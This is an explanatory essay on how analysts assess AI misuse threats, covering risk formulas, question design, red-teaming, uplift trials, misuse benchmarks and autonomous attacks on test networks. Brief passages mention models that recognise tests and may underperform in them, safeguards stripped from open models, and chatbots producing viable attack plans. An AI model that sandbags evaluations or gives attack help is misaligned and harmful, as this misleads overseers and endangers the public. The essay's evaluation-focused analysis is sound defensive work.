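# Threat assessments of AI misuse: capability, likelihood and implications

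## What is a threat assessment about?

A threat assessment is an analyst's reasoned judgement about harm that someone might deliberately cause, written for a person who has a decision to make. Governments have long commissioned such judgements about foreign armies, terrorists and spies, and they now also commission them about the misuse of artificial intelligence. Misuse means that a person or group deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write convincing fake letters from a bank, or a terrorist group consults one about growing a pathogen. The threat actor is the person, group or state whose possible action the analyst examines.

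Threat assessments of AI misuse exclude accidents and the possibility that an AI system might pursue harmful ends of its own. These risks are easy to confuse with misuse. The Federation of American Scientists points out in *Converging Risks* (2026) that people who worry about accidents, hostile users and uncontrollable AI all speak of "safety", though they propose very different tools for managing it.

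### Who writes assessments, and for whom

Intelligence agencies write for ministers, presidents and legislators, who have to set priorities and budgets. In the United States, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence publishes an unclassified Annual Threat Assessment. Government AI security institutes, such as the United Kingdom's, test AI models, and their findings inform officials considering regulation and developers designing safeguards. AI companies assess their own models before release, and some also publish accounts of misuse they have detected, as Anthropic did in August and November 2025. Companies have to decide whether to release a model, which requests it should refuse and which users' accounts to close.

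Think tanks mostly address policymakers. The Federation of American Scientists' report on AI and global security, for example, ends with recommendations to government. The Future of Life Institute funded the report, which drew on workshops with more than 300 people.

Many companies that don't build AI also employ cyber threat intelligence (CTI) analysts, who study the people likely to attack the company's networks. In *Helping CTI Analysts Approach and Report on Emerging Technology Threats and Trends*, a guide for the training organisation SANS, Doyle writes that these analysts cringe when an executive reads about a new technology and asks, "Should we care about this?"

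### Three questions

The executive's request has no single answer because it combines at least three questions: whether an actor could do some harm, how probable a harmful event is, and what would follow from a new development. This division is a working distinction rather than official doctrine, and it is useful because each question needs different evidence.

Capability means what a stated actor could accomplish with stated tools and resources, whether or not it tries. For example, a capability question about a gang that extorts money from hospitals is whether five people with a commercial AI model, $20,000 and no inside help could break into a regional hospital's network and lock its patient records. The evidence comes from tests of AI models, from trials that compare people who have a model with people who have only the best other tools (the difference is the model's uplift), and from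 what investigators know about the skills, money and equipment of real groups. A test of the model alone shows only the model's capability. The Federation of American Scientists cautions that a jump in test scores may not carry over to reliable performance in the field, and that a failed deployment does not prove that the underlying progress is an illusion. It judges that AI can lower the informational barriers to biological weapons, but that the experimental difficulties remain significant. A test of a model's knowledge of biology does not measure those difficulties.

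A likelihood question is about the probability that a specific event will happen by a specific date, such as criminals using AI to close an American hospital's emergency department for more than a week before the end of 2027. To answer it, an analyst needs counts of past attacks, knowledge of who wants to carry out such an attack and what has held them back, and usually the judgement of forecasters. Counts are harder to use with AI because someone has to decide which past cases resemble the present one. The Federation of American Scientists observes that an analyst who likens AI to cryptocurrencies will expect a very different future from one who likens it to electricity or to an alien species.

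An implications question starts from a supposition. If anyone could download a model that found and exploited software flaws as well as a professional does, what would follow for hospitals, the gangs that attack them and the firms that insure them? The answer is a chain of causes and effects, with each link supported by evidence such as how quickly hospitals install security updates, how gangs have responded to cheaper tools in the past, and what a week offline costs. The chain should also include defenders, since the same model would help software suppliers find their own flaws first. An analyst can answer the question without judging whether the model will ever exist.

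If no actor could carry out an attack, its probability is close to zero, so good evidence of incapacity largely answers both the capability question and the likelihood question. Good evidence of capability is a much weaker guide to likelihood. For example, most adults could set fire to a neighbour's house, but very few do.

Well before AI became a concern, the US Department of Homeland Security often gave little weight to its highly uncertain estimates of which attacks terrorists would attempt, and relied instead on estimates of the damage, which were easier to make. In *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), which the US Congress had requested, a National Research Council committee called this unacceptable and asked the department to state the uncertainty openly.

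### Intent, capability and opportunity

Older schemes divide the subject by ingredient. In 1958 the American political scientist J. David Singer, writing about the arms race, expressed the threat that one state perceives in another as a product:

perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent

Intent means an actor's wish and decision to cause a given harm. Multiplying the two factors makes sense because the threat is zero if either factor is zero. A heavily armed ally causes no alarm, and neither does a hostile state with no means of attack. The word "estimated" matters because Singer was concerned with what leaders believe about a rival, and leaders can be wrong. The Federation of American Scientists uses nearly the same formula for AI, "Threat = Intent × Capability", but drops "estimated". Its own discussion supports keeping the word, because outsiders can hardly verify what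 a rival's AI systems do, so in a crisis beliefs about the systems may matter more than their performance.

Analysts of cyber threats add opportunity, an opening that lets a particular actor reach a particular target. Doyle has the organisation ask whether the actor has a motive to break in, whether it has the necessary knowledge, skills and tools, and whether the organisation has left anything exposed that an attacker could use. New technology can change more than one of these answers, since attackers may use it as a tool and the organisation may expose more of itself by adopting it. For example, a hospital that connects an AI assistant to its patient records may have given intruders another way in, even if none of them uses AI.

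### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Neither Singer's formula nor the cyber analysts' triad has a term for severity, which means how much harm an event does if it happens. A third scheme, common in American homeland security, does:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

The Federation of American Scientists applied this scheme to AI in May 2026. Threat covers actors, their intentions and their capabilities. Vulnerability is a weakness in a technical system, an institution or a piece of infrastructure that lets a threat take effect. Consequence is the resulting harm. The federation's companion briefing, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, applies the scheme to a cyberattack. AI tools speed up everything from reconnaissance to writing the code that exploits a flaw, which makes people who already meant harm more capable of it. The vulnerability lies in complicated digital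 systems and in staff who can be fooled by a well-targeted message. The consequences may extend beyond one breach to disrupted infrastructure and, between states, to misperception and escalation.

Users of the formula disagree on what "threat" means. The Department of Homeland Security compiled a glossary, DHS (2010), partly because its branches had used such terms inconsistently. The glossary's definition covers any "natural or manmade occurrence, individual, entity, or action" with the potential to do harm, which includes hurricanes. FEMA, the federal emergency agency, reproduces this definition. But the National Research Council records that the department's guidance for grants in 2009 had defined threat as "the likelihood of an attack occurring". The Federation of American Scientists uses the word to cover actors and their capabilities. A minister who reads that the threat is "high" therefore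 has to look up the definition to know whether the analyst assessed capability or likelihood.

Vulnerability has a more settled meaning when it is expressed as a number. The department usually measures it as the likelihood that an attack succeeds if someone attempts it, according to a glossary entry that the IADC Lexicon reprints in *Vulnerability (degree)*.

| Part of a scheme | What it describes | Question it helps to answer |
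|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the actor could accomplish | Could this actor do it? |
| Intent | Whether the actor wants and has decided to do it | How probable is the event? |
| Opportunity | Whether the target offers an opening | Could this actor do it to this target, and how probable is an attack while the opening lasts? |
| Threat, as a probability | The chance that someone attempts an attack | How probable is the event? |
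| Vulnerability | Weakness in the target, or the chance that an attempt succeeds | Could this actor do it to this target, and how probable is success? |
| Consequence, or severity | The harm that the event does | What would follow? |

Opportunity and vulnerability each appear under two questions because both describe a target in relation to an attacker. For example, a gang may be able to break into a neglected clinic but not a bank.

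Consequence, meaning the severity of a single event, is only part of the implications question. A new AI model may also change who attempts attacks, what defenders buy and which targets are worth attacking. Severity also can't be reduced to a single figure. The National Research Council notes that the same attack might kill a few people or thousands, depending on the emergency response and even the wind, and that the relative importance of different kinds of loss is a political question.

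### The objection to multiplying

Louis Anthony Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, argued that this formula is a poor guide to defending against terrorists. One of the faults he pointed out is that it leaves out correlations among its terms. Because terrorists look for weakness, a defender who changes a target's vulnerability also changes the probability of an attack on it.

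An invented example shows the effect. A successful attack on either of two ports, one in the north and one in the south, would kill 1,000 people, and an attempt on either has a 50% chance of success. Analysts expect one attack, with a probability of 0.8 for the northern port and 0.2 for the southern. Expected deaths are 0.8 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 400 in the north and 100 in the south, or 500 in all. The government spends its whole budget in the north and cuts an attacker's chance of success there to 10%. The analysts now calculate 80 + 100 = 180 expected deaths. But the attackers notice the new defences and go south, so expected deaths are 1 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 500, the same as before the spending. The analysts were wrong to keep the probabilities of attack at 0.8 and 0.2 when the vulnerabilities changed.

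The National Research Council contrasts storms, which strike at random, with terrorists, who are drawn to soft targets. It rated the department's models for natural hazards as near the state of the art, but found none of the department's other methods yet adequate to support its decisions. Polio, which the Federation of American Scientists uses to illustrate the formula, is also an easier case than terrorism, because vaccination reduced both people's vulnerability and the effective threat, whereas protecting one port may only send attackers to another.

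The formula can mislead even if the defences are kept secret. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine an attacker with two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can guard heavily against one plan, which cuts its toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts each toll to 200,000. Plan B looks better for the attacker, so a conventional analysis recommends guarding against B alone.

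If the attacker can learn for certain beforehand whether plan B would work, he uses it when it would, which has probability 0.6, and otherwise falls back on plan A. Guarding against B alone then saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 expected lives, while guarding thinly against both saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000. If he cannot investigate, he tries B, and the conventional advice is right, because guarding against B alone still saves 540,000 expected lives but guarding thinly against both saves only 480,000. The better defence therefore depends on what the attacker can find out, which the formula leaves out. This omission matters particularly for AI misuse, because the Federation of American Scientists counts reconnaissance and target identification among the tasks that AI improves.

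Ezell and colleagues, who had defended this kind of calculation, replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts cannot consider information that terrorists have and analysts lack. They argued that the whole framework should be abandoned because it does not collect the information a defender needs, such as how much each possible measure would reduce the risk.

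A National Research Council committee judged the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism, but kept the three parts as a way of organising information. It advised the Department of Homeland Security to write risk = f(threat, vulnerability, consequence), which means only that risk depends on all three in some way the analyst still has to work out. The Federation of American Scientists takes the same position on AI, citing Cox and calling the formula a heuristic.

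Despite the objection, the parts are still useful as a checklist. An analyst who has asked who might attack, what is exposed and how much harm would result has left fewer gaps than one who has only tested an AI model. But the checklist also needs to cover how attackers would respond to each defence. Cox recommended two-level models, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to every possible defence before choosing one. Using such a model, the defender would split the budget between the two ports. If spending half the budget at each port cuts an attack's chance of success there to 30%, the attackers gain nothing by switching ports, and expected deaths fall from 500 to 300.

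## How is a vague worry turned into a question that can be answered?

A checklist of actors, weaknesses and harms is only useful to an analyst who has a definite question. "AI could help criminals attack hospitals" is a common kind of worry, but it is too vague for any event to prove it wrong. Ten years without an attack would not disprove it, because "could" means only that an attack is possible. "Help" may include a chatbot correcting the spelling in a ransom note, and "attack" may mean anything from a fake invoice to the loss of every patient record.

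The sentence also doesn't help anyone choose between decisions. A hospital director who accepts it can't tell whether to buy offline backups or train staff to spot fake emails. A company that sells an AI model can't tell which requests the model should refuse. A minister who agrees with it could use it to argue for strict regulation or could do nothing.

### What a question has to fix

An analyst can turn a vague worry into an answerable question by specifying seven things. The table gives an example for a capability question, using invented figures.

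| What to fix | Example |
|---|---|
| The AI system and its safeguards | A named commercial model, as customers buy it, with its misuse filters switched on |
| The actor and its resources | Five people with ordinary programming skills, $20,000 and no inside help |
| The act | Breaking into the network and encrypting patient records |
| The target | A 200-bed regional hospital that installs security updates within a month |
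| The period | Eight weeks of work |
| The comparison without AI | An equally skilled group with a search engine and the intrusion tools already on sale |
| What counts as a yes | Staff can't open patient records for at least 24 hours |

A change to any row can change the answer. For example, if the commercial model refuses to help, the gang could switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and whose safeguards a skilled user can remove. A reassuring result for the commercial model therefore doesn't apply to the open-weight one.

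*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the early research on whether AI makes biological attacks easier. It argued that a sound answer requires a detailed description of the type of AI and a threat model, which is a step-by-step account of how a given actor could cause the harm. The type of AI matters because a chatbot that explains laboratory methods and a specialised program that designs proteins would help an attacker at different steps.

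Tests of AI misuse can easily leave out a comparison group without AI. In one early experiment that Peppin and colleagues describe, three small groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan a biological attack. The experimenters concluded that chatbots would make dangerous pathogens widely accessible. But every group had a chatbot, so the experiment couldn't show how much the students would have found with a search engine. The RAND Corporation later gave some of its 45 participants the internet alone and others the internet plus a language model, and the plans made with a model did not score significantly higher. The models in both studies are long out of date, but a test of today's models would still need a comparison group without AI.

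### The clairvoyance test

Decision analysts, who study how to choose well when outcomes are uncertain, test a question's wording by imagining a clairvoyant. She knows everything that will ever happen, including the contents of every server log, but she won't guess what the questioner meant. The question passes if she could answer it without asking what any word means; otherwise, the analyst has to rewrite it.

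Published questions are often too vague to answer. A survey in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked people to rate, from 0% to 100%, how likely it was that "in the next decade or two" there would be "major cyber attacks on civilian targets enabled by advanced AI". Even someone who knew the future would have to ask whether an attack 15 years from now counts, how much damage is "major" and which systems are "advanced". The survey's illustration adds to the confusion by mentioning military computer systems, although the question is about civilian targets. Two people who both chose 60% may have had very different events in mind. That may be acceptable in a survey of how worried the public is, but not in a forecast that a government will use for planning.

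Adding dates and thresholds fixes most of this wording, but "enabled" is harder to fix. It implies that the attack would have failed or never begun without AI. The clairvoyant knows what happens, but she doesn't necessarily know what would have happened without AI. An analyst can avoid the problem by asking about something observable, such as whether the attackers used a language model to write the code that got them in. The question of whether they needed the model can be left to uplift trials.

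A question can be clear enough to pass the test and still be worthless because nobody's decision depends on the answer. One example is whether the first ransom demand of 2028 will contain an even number of words.

### The hospital worry as three questions

The worry can be restated as a question about capability: "If 20 teams matching the description in the table attack a replica of the hospital's network with the AI model, and 20 equally skilled teams attack it without the model, how many in each group lock the patient records for at least 24 hours within eight weeks?" Suppose nine teams succeed with the model and two without it. The developer could respond by tightening the model's filters or delaying its release. The hospital would learn that a month is too long to wait before installing updates, but neither would learn from the test whether a real gang intends to attack.

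The likelihood version needs dates and an observable event: "During 2027, will criminals who break into a hospital's network force at least one American hospital to close its emergency department for more than seven days in a row, and will the hospital or the FBI state publicly by 30 June 2028 that the intruders used an AI model to write or run the code that got them in?" Requiring a public statement makes the question easy to settle, but it excludes any attack in which nobody detects or announces the use of AI.

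Some readers don't need the clause about AI. A health department planning emergency cover needs the probability of a week-long closure after any cyberattack, since patients need the same help whether or not AI wrote the code. An insurer setting premiums is in a similar position. A legislator considering rules for AI companies does need the clause, and would learn most by comparing the forecasts with and without it.

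The implications version of the question is "If a company releases, on 1 March 2027, an open-weight model that finds and exploits flaws in hospital software as well as a professional hacker does, how will the number of American hospitals that lose access to their records for at least 24 hours change over the following year, and through what steps?" The answer could help the company decide whether to give software suppliers access a few weeks before everyone else, and help officials decide whether to pay for faster security updates.

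The clairvoyant can't fully answer the implications question, because the question compares a year in which the company releases the model with the same year in which it doesn't. But an analyst can word each step of the reasoning so that the clairvoyant could settle it if the release goes ahead. One step might be that, by the end of 2027, at least half of American hospitals will install critical updates within seven days. If they don't, the analyst will know which part of the reasoning was wrong.

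### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

In a pre-mortem, people suppose that a plan has already failed and work out what went wrong. In October 2026, the computer scientist Stephen Casper and his co-authors applied this method to terrorism in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by the Belfer Center at Harvard's Kennedy School. The paper covers the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack that terrorists carry out with the help of AI, and the mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments that might contribute to it. It contains two hypothetical scenarios and ends with nine predictions that it describes as falsifiable.

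In an interview titled *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026), Casper explained that a terrorist attack counts as "major" if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or if it causes more than a billion dollars in damage. These thresholds come from definitions in some of the laws on advanced AI. The clairvoyant would have few questions about them, though she might ask whether the billion dollars includes lost business.

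The predictions concern how the first such attack may happen, so nobody can check them until one does. They are more useful to a developer choosing safeguards than to a minister who wants to know how soon to expect an attack. Casper also hopes the paper will speed up informed discussion after a first attack, so that governments and companies can prevent a second. Publishing predictions beforehand should help, because after an attack many people will believe they saw it coming.

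Two expectations that Casper described to Pazzanese show how much depends on wording, although a written prediction can include definitions that an interview leaves out. He thinks the kind of attack is fairly easy to predict, because companies and government institutes already concentrate on biological, chemical and cyber risks. Under the definition of "major" that he gave in the interview, a bombing that killed 60 people could prove him wrong if the bombers had planned it with a chatbot. But the Belfer Center describes the predictions as being about the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack. The bombing wouldn't count under that description, and a prediction that the attack will be one of these kinds could never be wrong.

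He also expects that the terrorists will probably have used either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed-weight model (one that the developer keeps on its own computers). The clairvoyant could easily tell an open-weight model from a closed-weight one, but she would have to ask what "poorly safeguarded" means. After an attack with a closed-weight model, almost everyone would call its safeguards poor, because they had failed. The prediction therefore needs a standard set before the attack. For example, safeguards might count as poor if a government institute's testers had already got past them in less than ten hours.

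### Restraint or vagueness?

Intelligence agencies have reasons to leave out details, but their readers disagree about how much. Two members of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, criticised the US intelligence community's 2026 Annual Threat Assessment. Emilio Iasiello, a cyber intelligence analyst, answered them in OODA Loop's *Why Restraint Defines the 2026 Threat Assessment*. By his account, the two critics complained that the assessment understated cyber threats and failed to name China's most dangerous hacking groups, Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. They also wanted more about Russia, which has attacked Ukraine's power grid.

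Iasiello replied that the unclassified assessment exists to tell the public which threats most concern the agencies. The companies that need details of a particular hacking group already get them in government briefings, and publishing more detail could expose sources and methods. He also warned that describing cyber threats more urgently than other threats could distort government spending. He thinks the best assessment is the most reliable one, even if others are more detailed or alarming.

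Iasiello has a good case for leaving out the names of hacking groups, since an official can divide a budget between cyber defence and other needs without them. His appeal to reliability is weaker, because readers can only find out whether an assessment is reliable if some of its judgements could turn out to be wrong. Agencies can also protect their sources without being vague. They could publish the probability that a foreign state will cut off power to more than 100,000 American homes before the end of 2027, and keep the evidence secret. The dispute was about cyber threats in general, but officials could publish forecasts of AI misuse in the same way.

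### The cost of precision

An analyst can answer a precise question well and still miss the threat. For *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026), who also co-wrote the pre-mortem, interviewed former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group that began in Nigeria. They told her they had started using AI years earlier, and she found that the group had made it part of both combat and daily operations. An analyst who asked only about cyber, biological and chemical attacks could answer every question correctly without noticing this use of AI.

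An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) makes the related complaint that AI companies, by concentrating on the most dangerous threats, may overlook more probable ones, such as attacks with conventional weapons. It recommends giving conventional threats about as much importance as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. Some evidence suggests that AI models can help with conventional attacks. According to Juelich, the US Government Accountability Office reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks, including bombings in American cities.

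Thresholds have a similar drawback. If terrorists killed or seriously injured 40 people in each of 20 attacks, there would be 800 casualties, but no attack would pass Casper's threshold of 50. This matters if AI mostly makes ordinary terrorism a little easier. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, published in July 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that the effects will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses.

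Analysts may also choose an event because it's easy to observe, even if it is only loosely connected to the harm. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, predicted an AI-related security incident severe enough for NATO or the United Nations to convene urgently. Its authors discussed in advance what would fulfil the prediction, and noted that the UN Security Council already debates AI at scheduled meetings. An emergency session is easy to observe, but diplomats decide whether to hold one, and they might prefer to deal with a very damaging attack quietly.

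Wording a question carefully doesn't help with an attack that nobody has imagined. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the central limitation of current analysis of catastrophic AI risk. Analysts need a list of possible catastrophes before they can assign probabilities, and they can't complete the list. They also tend to infer future risks only from past experience, which the paper calls the Lucretius problem.

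### Covering the broad worry with narrow questions

Analysts can reduce these drawbacks by asking several narrow questions that together cover the broad one. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) asks whether more frequent armed conflict outside of wars between great powers would increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism. The authors divide expected harm into how often terrorists attempt attacks, how often they succeed and how severe the results are. They judge an overall increase "likely or probable", a standard phrase for a range of probabilities. Because they also judge the parts separately, a reader can see where the evidence is thin. For example, they have low confidence in their judgements about terrorists using AI to coordinate with one another.

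A question about only one part of a risk, such as the number of attacks, can miss most of a change in the expected loss. Suppose gangs attempt 40 attacks on hospitals a year, 10% succeed, and each success closes an emergency department for five days. The expected loss is 40 × 0.10 × 5 = 20 days a year. If AI raises these figures to 50 attempts, 12% and six days, the loss becomes 50 × 0.12 × 6 = 36 days. The loss rises by 80%, although none of the three figures rises by more than a quarter. Cox's objection to multiplying still applies, since hospitals that improve their defences may change which targets the gangs choose. The set of questions therefore needs one about how attackers and defenders would respond to each other.

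The questions should also differ in scale. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records) estimated the probability of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, first from any source and then as a direct result of AI. They also made forecasts about a smaller AI harm event and the financial losses from cybercrime. A question about total losses includes thousands of small frauds that would each fall below any threshold for a major event.

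A catch-all question helps with attacks nobody has thought of. Suppose forecasters put the chance that criminals will close an emergency department for more than a week at 30%, and the chance that they will do so through one of the listed routes, such as stolen passwords or out-of-date software, at 20%. If both estimates are sound, there is at least a 10% chance of a closure by a route that isn't on the list. The analysts then know they should look for more routes, though not where to look.

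Carpenter and colleagues propose systematically generating and refining catastrophic scenarios before anyone estimates probabilities. An analyst can use such scenarios to check a draft set of questions. A colleague describes a harmful attack, and the analyst looks for a question whose answer the attack would change. If there isn't one, the set has a gap. For instance, a set that covered only cyber, biological and chemical attacks would miss a bombing planned with a chatbot.

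## How do analysts find out what an actor could do with AI?

Analysts rarely find exactly the evidence that a capability question calls for, even when the question is well worded. Paying 40 teams of hackers to attack a replica hospital, for example, would take months, and AI companies would release new models before the teams finished. Most published evidence comes from cheaper tests that leave out the human attacker, the defenders or a comparison with attacks made without AI.

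### The PPOu framework

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) sorts research on AI misuse into three stages: plausibility, performance and observed use. At the plausibility stage, researchers find out whether an AI system can do a particular harmful thing even once. At the performance stage, they measure how well the system does it. At the observed-use stage, they look for people using AI for that purpose in practice, through investigative journalism, incident databases and AI companies' monitoring of their customers.

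The paper presents the framework as a way to assess the likelihood of misuse, but says the first two stages focus mainly on what the machine can do. Capability bears on likelihood because criminals are more likely to adopt a tool that is cheap and reliable. This gives analysts a reason to expect an attacker to choose one tool over another, but not to expect an attack.

Analysts usually test plausibility by red-teaming, in which testers act as hostile users and try to get harmful help from the model. They can do this quickly and before the company releases the model. They don't always have to produce the harmful thing itself. If a model can design new harmless chemicals, for instance, testers may reasonably conclude that it could design harmful ones. Goldstein and Sastry also suggest a safety margin, which would count a model that falls just short as capable if later improvements could close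 the gap. *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes a plausibility test that the US Government Accountability Office ran on four popular chatbots.

A success at this stage shows that something is possible, but not how useful the model would be. Suppose a model gives correct instructions once in 500 attempts and convincing but wrong instructions the other 499 times. It passes the plausibility test, but a novice couldn't tell which answer to follow.

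Researchers who study performance use benchmarks, experiments and estimates of cost. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a standard way of marking them. It is cheap to run and easy to repeat, but the model may have seen the answers during training. Experiments can come closer to real conditions. Goldstein and Sastry describe one in which Kreps and Kriner tested whether someone could use a language model to fake public opinion. They sent letters, some written by people and some by a model, to 7,132 American state legislators, who answered the model's letters only a few per cent less often.

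Ethics limits experiments on what an actor could do with AI. To learn how a Russian propaganda agency would use a new model, researchers would have to give the agency the model. Instead, they have to use students, volunteers or hired experts, who may differ from real attackers in skill, patience and motive.

### Failed tests and weak elicitation

When a model fails a test, either it can't do the task or the testers didn't get its best performance. Getting that performance is called elicitation. Testers can reword a request, provide software tools, allow more attempts or train the model further on the task. Goldstein and Sastry call the difficulty of interpreting a failure the "capability elicitation problem". They cite a study in which a model did better when its instructions began with "Take a deep breath", a phrase a tester could easily not think to try.

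A test can also miss an ability by chance. If a model can complete a task in 5% of attempts, the probability that 20 attempts all fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With 60 attempts, it falls to about 5%. A determined attacker may be able to make thousands of attempts.

The number of tokens, or fragments of text, that a model may read and write matters for long tasks. When the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it charted how far each model got with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. Such a chart shows whether a model had stopped making progress or had run out of tokens.

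Newer models are also harder to assess because they often recognise that they are being tested. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that a model may underperform in an uplift trial if it recognises the trial, and offers this as a possible explanation for a dip in Claude Opus 4.6's results.

A finding that a model can't do a task is most convincing when the testers tried hard to get it to succeed. If a model fails even after being trained on the task, the version without that training would probably fail too. AI companies usually know best how to get their own models to perform well, but Goldstein and Sastry note that they may have reasons not to test thoroughly, such as pressure to launch. Outside testers have fewer such reasons, but they may lack the access or experience they need.

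In a test of what novices can do with a model, weak elicitation is part of what the test measures, because real novices also ask clumsy questions. It causes error only if the novices in the test have had much less practice than the people the analyst is worried about.

### Uplift and the choice of comparison

Researchers measure uplift, the gain from using AI over the best other tools, by giving similar groups of people different tools and comparing their results. Whether a model looks dangerous can depend on what it is compared with.

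In the invented hospital experiment, nine of 20 teams succeeded with a new commercial model and two of 20 succeeded with a search engine and ordinary hacking tools, so the uplift is 45% − 10% = 35 percentage points. If a third group of 20 teams used a free open-weight model from last year and eight of them succeeded, the new model would add only 45% − 40% = 5 percentage points compared with that group.

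Both figures are correct, but they suit different decisions. A hospital that wants to know how much AI has increased the danger needs the 35-point figure. A company deciding whether to release the new model may care more about the five-point figure, since the gang could already download the older model. But a company that looks only at the smaller figure can miss how much the risk grows over many releases. If 12 successive models each add five points, every developer can truthfully report a small increase while the gang's chance of success rises from 10% to 70%.

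A model's marginal risk is the additional risk it creates compared with the tools an actor already has. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, written for the think tank CSIS in 2026, Carter Musheno reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a marginal-risk approach in its guidance on managing the misuse of AI models. Musheno recommends the same approach and applies it to different kinds of actors.

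Several baselines may be reasonable for the same attack. For cyberattacks, Goldstein and Sastry list specialised software, one person using that software, and a large team of people and machines. They recommend comparing a model with human experts if the worry is that it will carry out whole attacks by itself, and with existing software if the worry is about one technical task.

### How far AI moves different actors

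CSIS pictures each actor climbing a ladder towards a gate, the point at which a specific harmful outcome becomes feasible for that actor. The gate's height represents how hard the outcome is to achieve, not how much damage it would do. The rungs are what the actor can use to get there, such as expertise, money, equipment, materials and staff. Most actors already have some of these, and AI may add others, so the same model can make a great difference to one group and very little to another.

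| Actor and aim | What AI may add | What AI doesn't supply |
|---|---|---|
| A propagandist who wants political influence | Large amounts of text | An audience that trusts the source |
| A novice who wants to make a pathogen | Laboratory guidance | Materials, equipment and practical skill |
| A well-resourced laboratory or skilled insider with the same aim | Help with design and analysis | Physical materials and laboratory testing, though this actor may already have both |
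| An ordinary person who wants a nuclear weapon | Technical explanations | Nuclear material and specialised facilities |
| A state with a civilian nuclear industry and the same aim | Specialised analysis and help with procurement | Nuclear material and facilities, some of which the state may already have |
| A criminal group that wants to break into a network | Much or all of the technical work | An unguarded model, if the best ones refuse to help |

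The last entry in the table follows from how users get access to the strongest cyber models, and the other comparisons come from CSIS. CSIS considers cyberattacks the area in which AI can advance furthest by itself, because the whole operation takes place on computers. In biology and nuclear weapons, the need for physical materials still holds most people back.

In August 2026, researchers used AI to design genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. CSIS points out that the work required expert researchers, specially adapted models and extensive laboratory screening. The result is good evidence that AI can help a skilled laboratory, but analysts can infer little from it about what a novice could do with AI.

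CSIS recommends that once evaluators have specified the outcome, the actor and the actor's existing resources, they identify the obstacle that AI weakens and measure the change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise. It also recommends that they report which human and physical constraints remain and consider whether the same ability helps defenders.

The ladder makes the resources look more interchangeable than they are. Someone without nuclear material can't build a bomb, however good their instructions are. An evaluator therefore needs to know whether AI supplies something the actor was missing, which counting rungs doesn't show.

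### Single-prompt benchmarks

The simplest tests ask a model one question and grade the answer. In 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, published a benchmark of this kind for terrorism. According to its *AI Terrorism Blind Spot*, around a third of the responses from 27 leading models contained usable help for a would-be attacker. Open models with their safety controls removed complied with almost every request.

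The pilot covered nearly 2,500 responses, and the models refused outright 57% of the time. Each test was a single question, with no follow-up and no second attempt after a refusal, so a persistent user might get more help than the models gave in the pilot.

These results depend on both a model's knowledge and its tendency to refuse requests, which a threat assessment should keep separate. A very capable model that refuses every request and a small model with no useful knowledge would both score well. A developer can use the benchmark to find gaps in its safeguards, but the overall score is weak evidence of the limits of the model's ability.

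The average across 27 models is also less informative about an attacker than it may seem, because an attacker can choose which model to use. If the most compliant model gives good enough advice, the refusals of the other 26 don't matter. An analyst assessing a would-be terrorist should look at the most helpful model that person can access, and check whether its answers are accurate as well as forthcoming.

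Tech Against Terrorism calls the help AI gives "uplift", and its researchers compared the AI's answers with what a competent person could find by searching the web. This is better than no comparison, but it compares only text. The researchers did not test whether people with the AI's answers did better than people without them. Good instructions may not help a reader who misunderstands them or an experienced attacker who does not need them.

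METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, explains that companies used to cite biology test scores below those of human experts as evidence that their models posed little risk, but that models now beat experts on most of the benchmarks. OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Low scores could help to rule out a danger, but high scores don't show whether the knowledge helps anyone in a laboratory.

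### Autonomous attacks on test networks

Cyberattacks are easier to test in full than biological ones, because evaluators can build a simulated network, which AISI calls a cyber range, and let a model attack it. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a small, weakly defended company. AISI reported that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

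By December, AISI had a much harder range, described in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It was a better-secured network, and its builders had deliberately not included a route for an attacker. Both OpenAI models in the title took control of the network without human help in every completed run, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

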